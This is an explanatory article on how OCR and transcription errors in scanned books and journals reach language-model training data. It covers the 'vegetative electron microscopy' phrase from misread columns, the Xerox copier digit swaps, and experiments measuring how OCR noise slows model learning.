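# How transcription and OCR errors in authoritative archives become confident false statements by language models

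## How a printed page or a recording becomes training text

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of a page into text. Libraries, courts and newspapers have used it for decades to make their scanned holdings searchable. Speech recognition does the same job for recordings, and both make mistakes. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from billions or trillions of words, some of which now come from OCR. When the software reads 1837 as 1887, the wrong year can enter the training data as part of an authoritative book, and the model may later give it to a user as fact. The early steps in this process are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that a particular misreading caused a particular false answer.

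### Scanned books in the training data

The largest openly documented example comes from Harvard's library. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the OCR text of 983,004 of the library's public-domain volumes, which Google began scanning in 2006. The text contains 242 billion tokens, the words or pieces of words that models process. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, 97.7% of it from the Harvard books.

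The firmest evidence of how print becomes training text for commercial models comes from a copyright suit against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic bought millions of print books, often second-hand, for many millions of dollars. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away, turning each book into a PDF of page images with machine-readable text. Engineers then chose subsets of the scanned books and trained at least two models on them.

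Amazon also cuts and scans books, at a warehouse in Las Vegas. For *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026), a bookseller hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books, and the device turned up there. Amazon confirmed only that it buys books to develop and improve its products. In *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (Maiberg, 2026), a worker there described new books still in their wrapping, library discards, pallets of Japanese titles, and stapled government papers marked as presented to the British Parliament.

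AI companies buy enough physical books that the wholesaler Ingram wrote to publishers about it. In the letter, which Publishers Weekly (2026) printed, Ingram called the purchases a growing trend and offered to try to honor the wishes of publishers who would rather not sell to AI companies. Some of the reporting on these purchases should be read with caution. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* presented the book database ISBNdb as a company that sources printed books for AI developers, but ISBNdb later told Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, that it had never launched the service.

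The share of training text that comes from OCR varies widely between models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that PDFs, all processed with OCR, make up "a large fraction" of Beam's training corpus. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) reports that OCR output made up about 2% of the tokens in the main training stage of a Tamil model. Demand for OCR text seems to be rising. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) attributes the recent surge in new OCR systems to developers who turned to paper documents after running out of web text and getting poor results from AI-generated text.

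### From paper to text, step by step

Digitization starts with the scan, and a bad scan often can't be repaired later. Faded ink, torn paper, microfilm and careless framing all reduce accuracy. *SiDiaC-v.2.0* (2026), which describes a corpus of Sinhala books, reports that some volumes had been scanned sideways and others had two facing pages in a single landscape image. The text of those double-page scans came out in the wrong order, as if each book had been set in columns.

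In the next step, layout analysis, the software marks off blocks of text and decides in what order to read them. It typically fails by reading straight across a page with two columns, so that a line from the left column runs into a line from the right. The resulting sentences are usually nonsense, even though every word is correct. Occasionally they make sense, which is worse because the error is harder to notice. Advertisements also give the software trouble. In a set of 290,000 pages from nineteenth-century newspapers, *OCR and its problems* found the lowest predicted accuracy on front pages, which at that time consisted mostly of adverts.

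Software then converts the page image into text. Older programs match the shapes of single characters. Newer ones use a vision-language model (VLM), which reads the whole page at once. VLMs make far fewer errors on clean print, though they can also invent text. Shape matching confuses letters that look alike. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) gives the examples of "ri" read as "n" and "m" read as "iii", and uses "whicli" for "which" as its running example. Spacing errors were more common than misread words in the historical books that *Neural OCR Post-Hoc Correction of Historical Corpora* (2021) examined, where 54% of errors were words split in two, 3% were words run together and 43% were misread words.

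Some projects then correct the output automatically, usually against a word list. *OCR Context-Sensitive Error Correction Based on Google Web 1T 5-Gram Data Set* (2012) describes the usual first step, which is to look up each word in a very large list and search for a replacement if it is missing. The typical error at this step is to replace a word that was already correct. For example, if a rare surname was scanned correctly but is not in the list, the program may replace it with a common one.

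A plain text file doesn't record where each word stood on the page. Tables become strings of figures with no rows, and page numbers and running heads land in the middle of sentences. To clean this up, Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a small model to label each line by type. It was right 71% of the time, and it found only 7 million page-number lines across about 335 million pages, so many page numbers presumably remained in the text.

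Last, the model's developer filters the text for training. Reflection AI describes this step in unusual detail:

- One detector looks for pages on which the VLM fell into a loop and wrote the same words over and over. It caught 99.3% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages.
- Another removes blank or badly faded pages. It works from the page image, because the VLM sometimes writes text for an empty page.
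- The OCR model attaches a confidence score to each page, and the company drops any document whose average falls below 0.8.
- If more than 10% of a document's pages contain loops, the whole document goes. Otherwise the pipeline leaves out the bad pages and joins up the rest.

These filters remove text that is broadly unusable. Joining the pages also causes a small problem, since a sentence that ran onto a missing page may now continue with the first words of a different page.

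Recordings go through a shorter version of the same process. Software cuts the audio into segments, converts each into words, and adds punctuation and sometimes the names of speakers. Noise and overlapping voices cause errors, as faded print does on a page, and a wrong speaker label does the same kind of damage as a wrong column. Unlike OCR software, a speech recognizer nearly always produces real words, so when it mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" or drops the "not" from a sentence, the transcript still looks fine.

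### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a transcript's quality is the character error rate (CER). It requires ground truth, meaning a transcript that people have checked. The rate counts the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the correct text into the machine's version:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the correct text

Suppose a page has "born 1837" and the OCR software returns "bom 1887". Turning "rn" into "m" takes one substitution and one deletion, and turning 3 into 8 takes another substitution. That makes three errors in nine characters, counting the space, or a character error rate (CER) of 33%.

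Error rates on decent print are far lower, but they still leave many errors. At 98% character accuracy, a page of 2,000 characters has 40 wrong ones. If errors are independent, the chance that all four digits of a year are correct is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, so about 7.8% of years contain an error. A history book with 500 such dates would have about 39 wrong ones. In practice, errors cluster on damaged pages, so several may fall in one date while the next fifty are clean, which lowers the share of affected dates. On the other hand, software that uses surrounding words to resolve a doubtful letter gets much less help from them with a digit.

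The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to words. One wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error, so WER is normally well above CER. It can exceed 100% because words that the software adds also count as errors, but the total is divided only by the number of words in the correct text. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) measured a CER of 21.55% and a WER of 126.10% for Tesseract, a widely used free OCR program, on eighteenth-century Russian books.

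Nobody has verified transcriptions of a million books to check the text against, so large collections rely on scores that software assigns to its own or another program's output. These scores do not measure accuracy. *OCR and its problems* reports that the newspaper pages with the top score, a perfect 100, were blank. Harvard's volumes average about 88 out of 100 on two separate scores, one supplied by Google and one from a program that checks whether chunks of text look like valid language, but neither average means that 88% of the characters are right. The scores help users find the worst volumes, but not a single wrong date in a good volume.

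### Garbled and plausible errors

In the example above, "bom" and "1887" are both misreadings. "Bom" is a garbled error, which a reader or a program can spot because it is not a word. "1887" is a plausible error, which is harder to spot because it is a valid year. Research on spelling correction has long made the same distinction between "non-word" and "real-word" errors. *OCR Post-Processing Error Correction Algorithm using Google Online Spelling Suggestion* (2012) gives the example of "How is your day", which might come out as "Huw is your day" or "How is you day". Checking each word against a word list would catch "Huw" but miss "you", because "you" is a real word.

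Readers can sometimes spot a misread word from its context, because the error breaks the grammar, as in "How is you day". Misread digits are harder to spot, because swapping one digit for another still produces a valid number. Many proper names have the same problem. A sentence that gives someone's birth year as 1887 is grammatical whether or not the year is right, so a checker would have to know the correct year already or go back to the page to catch the error.

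Audits of training text can find only some transcription errors. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, nearly all of it from scans, and reports a search of every document for four signs of damage: a stray symbol inside a word, a digit stuck to a letter, a capital in the middle of a word, and a word of four or more letters without a vowel. These signs appeared in 1.83% of the scanned words and in 0.26% of the words in a clean, hand-transcribed collection, where they must be false alarms. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a careful estimate that 1.57% of the scanned words are garbled. The true error rate is higher by an unknown amount, because a wrong year or surname would show none of the four signs.

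Kumaresan and colleagues met the same problem while preparing data for an earlier model. A filter based on a word list failed to separate damaged Tamil from clean, because the OCR often turned one real word into another. In one case it changed only the first letter, turning நாடியும் into தாடியும். For the newer model they built a score for garbled text and checked it by reading 20 documents it had flagged and 20 it had not. Twelve of the flagged documents were garbled. Among ten unflagged OCR documents, three came from two-column pages with interleaved lines, which the score cannot detect. The score also flagged 29% of a collection of readable classical Tamil texts, because its word list comes from the modern web and old vocabulary is counted as damage. They state that none of their rules detects a misreading that produces a valid word.

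Filtering removes the garbled errors first, so those that remain are disproportionately the ones a reader would believe.

### The copiers that swapped digits

An error can also be in the scanned image itself, where it is harder to detect. In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office copier and found that the floor areas of some rooms had changed. One room was labeled as about 22 square meters, while a much larger room next to it was labeled as 14. Kriesel had switched OCR off, so the copier had changed the numbers in the image itself.

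Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (2013) explains how the copiers changed digits. To save space, the software cut each page image into small patches, grouped the patches that looked alike, stored one from each group, and used it in place of the others. If the matching was too loose, a 6 could be grouped with 8s, and the copier would print an 8 in its place. The image format, JBIG2, also allows a lossless method that corrects such mistakes by storing the difference between each patch and its replacement, but Xerox's machines seem not to have used it. One copier model made the same substitutions each time Kriesel scanned the plan, and another made different ones each time.

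Xerox at first said its factory settings were safe. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at those settings, and the company confirmed an eight-year-old bug that affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox began releasing patches in August 2013, but because there was no central list of customers, nobody could tell how many copiers received one.

Looking at the scan can settle an ordinary misreading, but here the scan itself is wrong. The false 8 looks right because it is a crisp, genuine 8 from elsewhere on the same page. OCR software would read it as an 8 with high confidence. A person typing up ground truth from the image would copy it too, and the measured character error rate would be zero. Kriesel caught the changes only because the numbers didn't fit a room's size on the plan or, in a table of costs, the ascending order of the column, where a 65 had become an 85. Kriesel points out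 that without the original sheet, nobody can prove what was printed there.

The case concerns office copiers and is not evidence that book scanners do the same. It is still relevant to discarding books after scanning. Readers who doubt the scan of a title in print can check another copy, but the scan of a stapled report that survives in a few places may become the only version anyone consults.

### From training text to a confident answer

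Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of a language model's training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely. This lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus, which for Beam was 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula doesn't measure truth, so if the text gives a person's birth year as 1887, the adjustment favors 1887 even if that year is wrong. Each adjustment has a tiny effect, and whether the model learns a given error depends on how often the error and the correct version appear in training and on how large the model is.

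Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, commonly examples of good answers to users' questions. It shapes how a model answers, including how confident it sounds, more than it shapes the model's knowledge. Kumaresan and colleagues fine-tuned their Tamil model on 222,662 examples, compared with 50 billion tokens of pretraining. OCR errors can also enter at this stage. In the fine-tuning data for their earlier model, they found a passage so damaged that 236 of its 242 consonants were the same letter. A language model used to rate quality had given the example 0.97 because the answer faithfully copied the only readable string in the passage.

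A retrieval system searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and gives the model the passages it finds. A misreading can therefore reach the user through a document that was never in the training data. If the software misread 1837 as 1887, a search for 1837 will miss the page, and a search that does find the page will give the model the wrong year and a respectable source to cite for it.

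A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about seventy of every hundred answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Because calibration is measured across many answers, a model can be well calibrated overall and still be almost certain of one misread date, particularly if the only document that mentions the date has it wrong. The printed page may have been smudged and the OCR software may have given the digit a low score, but plain text records neither fact, except in a few corpora that mark their errors.

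A confident falsehood is a false statement that a model presents as fact, or with high stated confidence, in reply to a question that has a correct answer. To blame it on transcription, one has to show that the original page or recording was right, that the transcript was wrong, and that the model's answer follows the transcript. This excludes hedged guesses and repetitions of errors that were already in the original. It also excludes a drop in a model's general ability after training on noisy text, because a model can learn less from a bad transcript without repeating any of its mistakes.

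## A phrase created by misread columns: "vegetative electron microscopy"

About two dozen scientific papers mention "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy (SEM), which images a surface by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. In microbiology, "vegetative" describes a bacterium that is growing and dividing rather than dormant as a spore. The phrase is probably the best-known case of a digitization error turning up in language models. There is good evidence that some models learned it from a bad scan, but much weaker evidence that models then put it into scientific papers. Many of those papers probably got it from a mistranslation.

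### Two columns read as one line

In the 1950s, *Bacteriological Reviews* printed its articles in two columns. On one page of a 1959 article by Strange, "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. The sentence on the left is about what happens to the vegetative cell wall, and the one on the right is about researchers who examined an effect using electron microscopy. Software that read straight across the page joined the words into "vegetative electron microscopy." The same error occurred with a second article from the same journal and decade.

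The rest of the joined line is presumably gibberish, as is usual when columns are misread, but these three words happen to form a grammatical phrase that sounds like the name of a laboratory method. Search engines index the extracted text, so a search for the phrase returns the 1959 article as if Strange had used the phrase in it.

### How the phrase surfaced in journals

In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym "Paralabrax clathratus" pointed out the phrase on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. It was in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research, the chemist mentioned the find to Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraud in scientific papers. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found several more papers with the phrase,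 most by authors from Iran.

Magazinov suggested on PubPeer that the phrase came from the 1959 article. In an interview, he proposed that an AI model could have picked it up from the misread text and repeated it in writing that a network of fraudsters then plagiarized in one paper after another.

The ibuprofen paper does show signs of a paper mill, a business that produces papers and sells authorship. Nicholas Wise, a researcher at Cambridge, matched it to an advertisement for authorship posted in Farsi on the messaging service Telegram. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation of a group of articles, citing concerns that included compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. Another publisher, MDPI, kept its paper but corrected "vegetative" to "scanning". The same correction changed "extracellular cells", another odd phrase the reviewers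 had missed, to "extracellular membrane".

In February 2024, *Agricultural wastes*, a review article by Saberi-Riseh, Gholizadeh Vazvani and colleagues, used the phrase in a passage on cellulose that bacteria make from date syrup. Elsevier at first defended the phrase. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief considered it short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov ridiculed this explanation because it would make bacterial cellulose a vegetative structure.

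Readers of the blog Language Hat then checked the review itself. In the comments on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, one pointed out that the sentence describes someone else's experiment, published by Moosavi and Yousefi in 2011. Another said the 2011 paper used scanning electron microscopy. The review had therefore credited two researchers with a method that doesn't exist, and the editor's explanation can't be right, because the original method had an ordinary name. Elsevier later issued a correction.

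In April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. That figure is approximate because a text search can also return articles that quote the phrase to criticize it, or old scans like the one from 1959, where the phrase exists only in the extracted text.

### The completion test

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) of Queensland University of Technology describe testing whether language models had learned the phrase. They gave the models snippets of the original 1950s articles and checked whether the models continued with the nonsense term or something sensible. A model that had seen only a correct transcript would have little reason to continue with "vegetative electron microscopy". If a model does so consistently, the misread version was probably in its training data.

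OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently completed the snippets with the phrase. Two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. The error was still present in two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

The only probabilities in the article are for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. This makes the phrase the model's first choice, but a ratio doesn't reveal how strongly the model favored it. Probabilities of 44% and 20% would give 2.2, and so would 2.2% and 1%. If the figure compares the phrase as a whole with its nearest rival, the phrase had a probability of at most about 69%, because the two together can't exceed 100%:

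p + p/2.2 ≤ 1, so p ≤ 2.2/3.2 ≈ 0.69

The team compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and named Common Crawl, a free archive of pages copied from billions of websites, as the most likely source of the text. The tracing depended on OpenAI's disclosure that it had used Common Crawl for GPT-3, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. Many AI companies train on the same archive, which would explain why a model from Anthropic also produced the phrase.

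### Reciting a passage and asserting a fact

The test is good evidence that the models memorized misread text, but it doesn't show that they would tell a user the technique exists. The prompt is a snippet from a 1959 article, so the model's task is to continue that article. If its training data included a version with the columns run together, a model that writes "vegetative electron microscopy" is accurately reproducing a bad transcript. It isn't making a confident false statement, because nobody has asked it a question.

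One could test for that by asking a model which techniques can image bacterial cellulose and checking whether it mentions the phrase unprompted. Asking what vegetative electron microscopy is used for would be less informative, because models sometimes answer as if a made-up term were real. One would have to compare the answers with answers about an invented technique, such as "dormant electron microscopy", that no training text mentions. Snoswell and colleagues report only text completions.

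It is also unclear how widely models use the phrase beyond the passage that produced it. Prompting a model with snippets from other articles about bacterial spores, whose columns the software had read correctly, would help settle this. If the model inserted the phrase there too, it would have learned to use the phrase more generally. If the phrase appeared only after the text from *Bacteriological Reviews*, the model would just be reproducing one damaged page, and few users would ever see the error.

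Differences between the models also weaken the dating. Witzenberger told Freethink that because older models don't produce the phrase, "we know kind of when this must have happened". GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in size as well as in training data. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, while the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so a small model might be trained on a passage without retaining it. BERT is an even looser comparison, since Google trained it to fill in missing words, not to continue a text.

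In this case the difference in training data is probably enough to explain the result. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a relatively small set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which is unlikely to have included a scanned bacteriology article. It is still an inference that GPT-3 learned the phrase from Common Crawl, because its training data also included two collections of books whose contents OpenAI has not published. Searching Common Crawl for the misread passage would settle whether it was there, but the team points out that the archive runs to millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large companies can process. A later section describes tools that make such searches of training data practical for a few models.

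The results also can't be applied to current models, since the newest models tested date from 2024. Many news articles from 2025 explain why the phrase is nonsense, and later models have probably trained on some of them. Such a model might explain the error correctly when asked about it and still reproduce it when given the old passage.

### A second origin in Farsi

Two Iranian papers used "vegetative electron microscopy" in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so language models can't be the source of the phrase in the earliest modern papers.

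A Reddit user offered a simpler explanation in a comment that readers copied to Retraction Watch. In Farsi, "scanning" is روبشی and "vegetative" is رویشی. The words differ in one letter, which has one dot beneath it in the first word and two in the second. Snoswell and colleagues accept this as the likely origin of the 2017 and 2019 examples. It is a plausible error, like 1887 for 1837. Someone could have mistyped the Farsi text, or a person or program could have mistranslated it.

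The papers support the mistranslation theory. A commenter at Language Hat noticed that many of them print the abbreviation "SEM" right after the phrase, and some name the instrument, a Philips XL-30. The phrase evidently referred to a scanning electron microscope, with only the word "scanning" mistranslated. The same commenter doubted that a human translator would overlook the mismatch between "vegetative" and the S in "SEM", but thought translation software easily could. Another commenter disagreed, having personally missed errors in plain view.

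The concentration of the papers in Iran supports the same conclusion. People worldwide use language models to write and edit papers, so a phrase that came mainly from the models should turn up in many countries. Scanning electron microscopy is also routine in materials science and biology, so if models often replaced "scanning" with "vegetative", the phrase should have appeared in far more than 22 papers by 2025.

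Language models may still have played some role. The phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, which led the Queensland team to examine the models. But paper mills reuse text, and a single mistranslated paragraph about methods could spread through copying alone. The cause is hard to determine even for individual papers. One Retraction Watch reader found the phrase in the abstract of a 2020 Iranian paper, and another found that it appeared in the web version but not the PDF. A translation program or a person could be responsible.

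The two errors may also have reinforced each other. One Language Hat commenter imagined an overworked translator who comes up with "vegetative electron microscopy", doubts it and looks it up. The search returns a respectable journal from the 1950s, and the translator keeps the phrase without opening the page. In that scenario, the bad scan would have misled the translator without any language model being involved. No direct evidence shows that this happened, but it would explain how a phrase so obviously wrong to a microscopist survived a check.

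Freethink reported that the Queensland team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory, which overstates what the test showed. Anyone can confirm the misread columns by looking at the printed page, and the completions are strong evidence that the misread text reached the models. Nobody has shown that a model supplied the phrase to any of the 22 papers. Proving it would require a draft or a chat log, or at least a paper whose surrounding sentences match a model's output more closely than they match earlier papers.

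### Searching for nonsense phrases

Magazinov had already studied strange wording in scientific papers with Cabanac and Labbé. Their paper *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gave that name to odd substitutes for established terms, usually made by replacing each word with a synonym. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" becomes "flag to clamor", and "remaining energy" becomes "leftover vitality". They suspected that the people who wrote such phrases had misused software for translating, rewriting or generating text. Such rewriting can hide copied passages from plagiarism checkers, which search for matching words.

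The phrase has a different origin from most tortured phrases, because "vegetative" is not a synonym for "scanning", but the same method can find both. Cabanac and colleagues found their first tortured phrases by chance while reading. They searched for those phrases, read the papers that contained them, and added any further odd wording to their list. In May 2021 they ran a list of 30 phrases through Dimensions, a full-text search engine for academic papers. The Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches.

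Someone still has to read the results, because a match can be a false positive. "Enormous information" is a tortured version of "big data", but a person might also write it naturally. Dimensions also ignores punctuation, so it can match words from two separate sentences. This resembles the original error, in which software joined words from separate columns.

Cabanac later developed the Problematic Paper Screener, which automates the search. According to Retraction Watch, it checks 130 million articles every week with nine detectors, which look for known suspicious phrases, synonyms that disguise plagiarism and signs of AI-generated text. The screener flagged 78 papers in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*, the journal that had published the ibuprofen paper. "Vegetative electron microscopy" joined the screener's list only after the chemist noticed the phrase and the Spanish newspaper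 *El País* mentioned it in 2023.

The screener can't find a phrase that nobody has reported. Its list grows most easily when bad phrases occur together, because a paper with one often has several. A scanning error may produce the only bad phrase in an otherwise sound article, so no known phrase would lead anyone to it. The completion test has the same limit, since researchers have to know which words to look for before they can test a model. In this case the search began because a chemist recognized that the technique was nonsense.

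Language Hat mentions one other phrase that seems to have come from a bad scan. A blogger, Q. Pheevr, found "shake my booty" in an 1863 English edition of *Don Quixote*, and a commenter attributed it to the same kind of error. The phrase stood out because it was funny and obviously modern. There is no evidence that a language model has learned it.

### Removing the phrase from training data

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", meaning an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is almost impossible to remove. Reinforcement can happen when text written by one model becomes training data for the next, so the phrase could reach a new model even if its developer had left out the original scans. François Chollet, an AI researcher outside the team, told Freethink to expect more of this as training sets take in more machine-written text.

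The team points out that deleting every document that contains the phrase would also remove legitimate mentions, including their own article about the error. An exact search might even catch explanations of the error more reliably than the error itself. People who write about the phrase spell it out exactly, but in the text of a scanned page, a line break or a hyphen may split the words, and the search could miss them.

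Running better OCR on the two old articles would repair the source and keep the science in them, but it would not fix the papers that repeat the phrase. A developer could remove the papers that use the term as a real technique and keep the ones that discuss it as an error. Telling them apart takes a reader or a capable model, which is manageable for one famous phrase. The team's description of what may have happened, "permanently embedded", is therefore too strong for this example. Their tests show that the error lasted from GPT-3 in 2020 to models released in 2024. During that period, few people had heard of it and developers had little reason to look for it.

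## What OCR errors cost a model trained on pre-1931 text

The false microscopy phrase came from two old journal articles. Most OCR errors are less memorable, but in large numbers they make text harder for models to learn from. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that models trained on raw OCR text had only 30% of the "learning efficiency" of models trained on human transcripts of the same texts. The figure is an average over many tests of general ability. It doesn't measure how many misread names and dates a model states as fact, and there seems to be no published count of those.

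### A model that learned only from transcribed pages

Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter language model that Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

An ordinary model learns mostly from web pages, which people typed. If a scanned book gives it a wrong birth year, a hundred web pages may give it the right one, so the damage is hard to detect. Nothing published before 1931 was digital, so a person or a program had to transcribe every word of talkie's training text from a physical page, and there was no clean modern text to make up for the errors.

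That makes talkie useful for studying the effects of digitization, but it differs from ordinary models in the age, style and subjects of its training text. To isolate the effect of OCR, the team had to keep the texts the same and change only the transcription.

### The same texts in three versions

The team compared human transcriptions of pre-1931 texts with the output of conventional OCR software and with OCR output cleaned using regular expressions (search patterns that find strings of a given form, such as a stray symbol in the middle of a word). Averaged over 63 evaluations, raw OCR text gave 30% of the learning efficiency of the human transcripts, and cleaned OCR text gave 68%.

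In the raw text of one page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "The people" appears as "^he people", "City" appears as "Cit4", and pieces of different lines run together. Pattern matching can easily delete the caret, but it can't put the lines back in order.

Cleaning recovered 38 of the 70 missing percentage points, so more than half of the loss came from damage that a simple program can reduce. The other 32 points could have come from garbled words that the patterns didn't match, lines in the wrong order, plausible errors, or good text that the cleaning removed, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

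Other projects show that cleaning can remove a lot of good text. The pipeline behind the Polish corpus in *Wieszcz-XIX* dropped lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. Those lines made up about 12% of the text but contained 52% of its digits, so the filter removed many tables, price lists and dated lines. Kumaresan and colleagues read 41 Tamil passages that one of their rules had rejected and found that 37 were usable. A filter like the Polish one could improve a model's general ability but leave it with fewer dates and figures to learn.

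OCR errors probably slow learning. A misread word often breaks into a string of rare tokens, and the model spends training on predicting strings that follow no rule. The misread word is also less useful for predicting the words after it. Kumaresan and colleagues tested a small trial model on different types of text and found that it was worst at predicting text resembling OCR output from books, though unfamiliar vocabulary may have contributed.

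### Two readings of 30%

Levine and colleagues describe their result using two very different quantities. Their chart shows "learning efficiency", but they write that models trained on OCR text reach 30% of the performance for a given amount of compute. They also round 68% up to 70% in the text.

Efficiency can mean a ratio of compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. One would find how much compute each model needs to reach the same score:

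efficiency = compute needed with human transcripts / compute needed with OCR text

On this reading, 30% means that a model needs about 3.3 times as much compute (1/0.30) to get the same result from raw OCR text. With cleaned text, it needs about 1.5 times as much.

The other reading compares scores after equal amounts of compute. Suppose a model trained on human transcripts gets 50% on a test with four options per question. Thirty percent of that is 15%, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing, so the 30% would have to apply only to the part of the score above chance. The model trained on OCR text would then get 25 + 0.30 × 25 = 32.5%.

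The compute reading implies a much smaller drop, because scores usually rise slowly as compute grows. If the score on this imaginary test rises by 8 points with every tenfold increase in compute, 3.3 times less compute lowers the score by 8 × log₁₀(3.3), or about 4 points. The model would get 46% instead of 32.5%.

The team probably meant the compute reading, since it fits the chart's label and is a common way to compare training data. But they don't give the formula or the OCR text's error rate, so anyone quoting the 30% should include the original wording.

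If the compute reading is right, bad OCR also wastes text. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so for a model of fixed size, 3.3 times the compute means 3.3 times the tokens. If the ratio held at talkie's scale, 260 billion tokens of raw OCR text would train a model about as well as 78 billion tokens of human transcripts. This matters because the supply of pre-1931 text, unlike compute, is fixed. Developers are not yet close to exhausting it, as Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens.

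On either reading, the result is weak evidence about false statements. If OCR software changed fifty birth years in a biographical dictionary to other valid years, the sentences would still be grammatical, and a model could learn as much English from them as from the correct ones. Its scores would barely change unless the evaluations included questions about those fifty people. Plausible errors like these are the most likely to become confident false answers, but they probably account for very little of the lost efficiency.

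### An earlier experiment in four languages

Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, had already used a similar design on a much smaller scale. They took Dutch, English, French and German texts that existed both as OCR output and as corrected transcripts, and trained two copies of each model from scratch, one on each version.

| Language | Characters in corpus | Character error rate | Word error rate |
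|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.7 million | 28.6% | 53.6% |
| English | 6.6 million | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| French | 10.6 million | 6.4% | 19.3% |
| German | 15.9 million | 24.0% | 81.3% |

The German error rates are less certain than the others because they cover only the 17% of documents in which the two versions lined up exactly.

These models don't answer questions, so Todorov and Colavizza compared what the two copies had learned about words. Such models represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. For each word, the researchers listed the k closest words in each copy and calculated the share that appeared on both lists:

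overlap = words on both lists / k

In French, where the OCR was fairly good, the best models' lists overlapped by more than 80% when they contained the closest 5% of the vocabulary. Two random lists of that length would share about 5%. In German, the overlap reached 80% only when the lists contained 55% of the vocabulary, and random lists of that length would share 55%. Some disagreement would occur even without OCR errors, since most of these models start from random numbers, but across languages, agreement was clearly lower where the OCR was worse.

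Simpler methods, which learn by counting or predicting nearby words, mostly held up better than BERT and ALBERT, which use the transformer design behind today's chatbots. But BERT and ALBERT did best on German, which had the largest corpus, so the advantage of simpler methods may disappear with more data. Talkie's corpus is many thousands of times larger than any of the four.

This experiment was even less suited to finding misread facts. Before training the simpler models, Todorov and Colavizza deleted all numbers and any word that occurred fewer than five times. They also compared only words found in both versions of a corpus. These steps excluded misread years and most rare surnames from the comparison.

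### The twin trained on web text

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same architecture and training compute, on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on average. The two were similar in basic language understanding and in working with numbers, but talkie was clearly behind on knowledge questions.

Some of the questions are unfair to talkie because they are about things that happened or came into use after 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The team suspects that poor OCR and the different subjects covered in old books explain the rest. Comparing talkie with its twin doesn't show how much is due to each, since a web page differs from a 1920s book in both ways.

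Questions from talkie's own period give a different result. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers taken almost entirely from texts of the time. In one version of the test, a model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Scored this way on questions of knowledge and inference, talkie was correct 44.0% of the time and its twin 34.1%. So a model trained on transcribed pages, errors included, can answer questions about its own period better than a model trained only on web text.

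There are two reasons to discount that lead somewhat. Some of the wrong options are wrong because they sound modern, so talkie could reject them without knowing the answer. Talkie may also have seen some of the answers in training, because Underwood and colleagues started their selection of texts from the Harvard collection described earlier, and talkie's team drew on work by the group that released it. Underwood and colleagues checked four other models for memorization, but not talkie.

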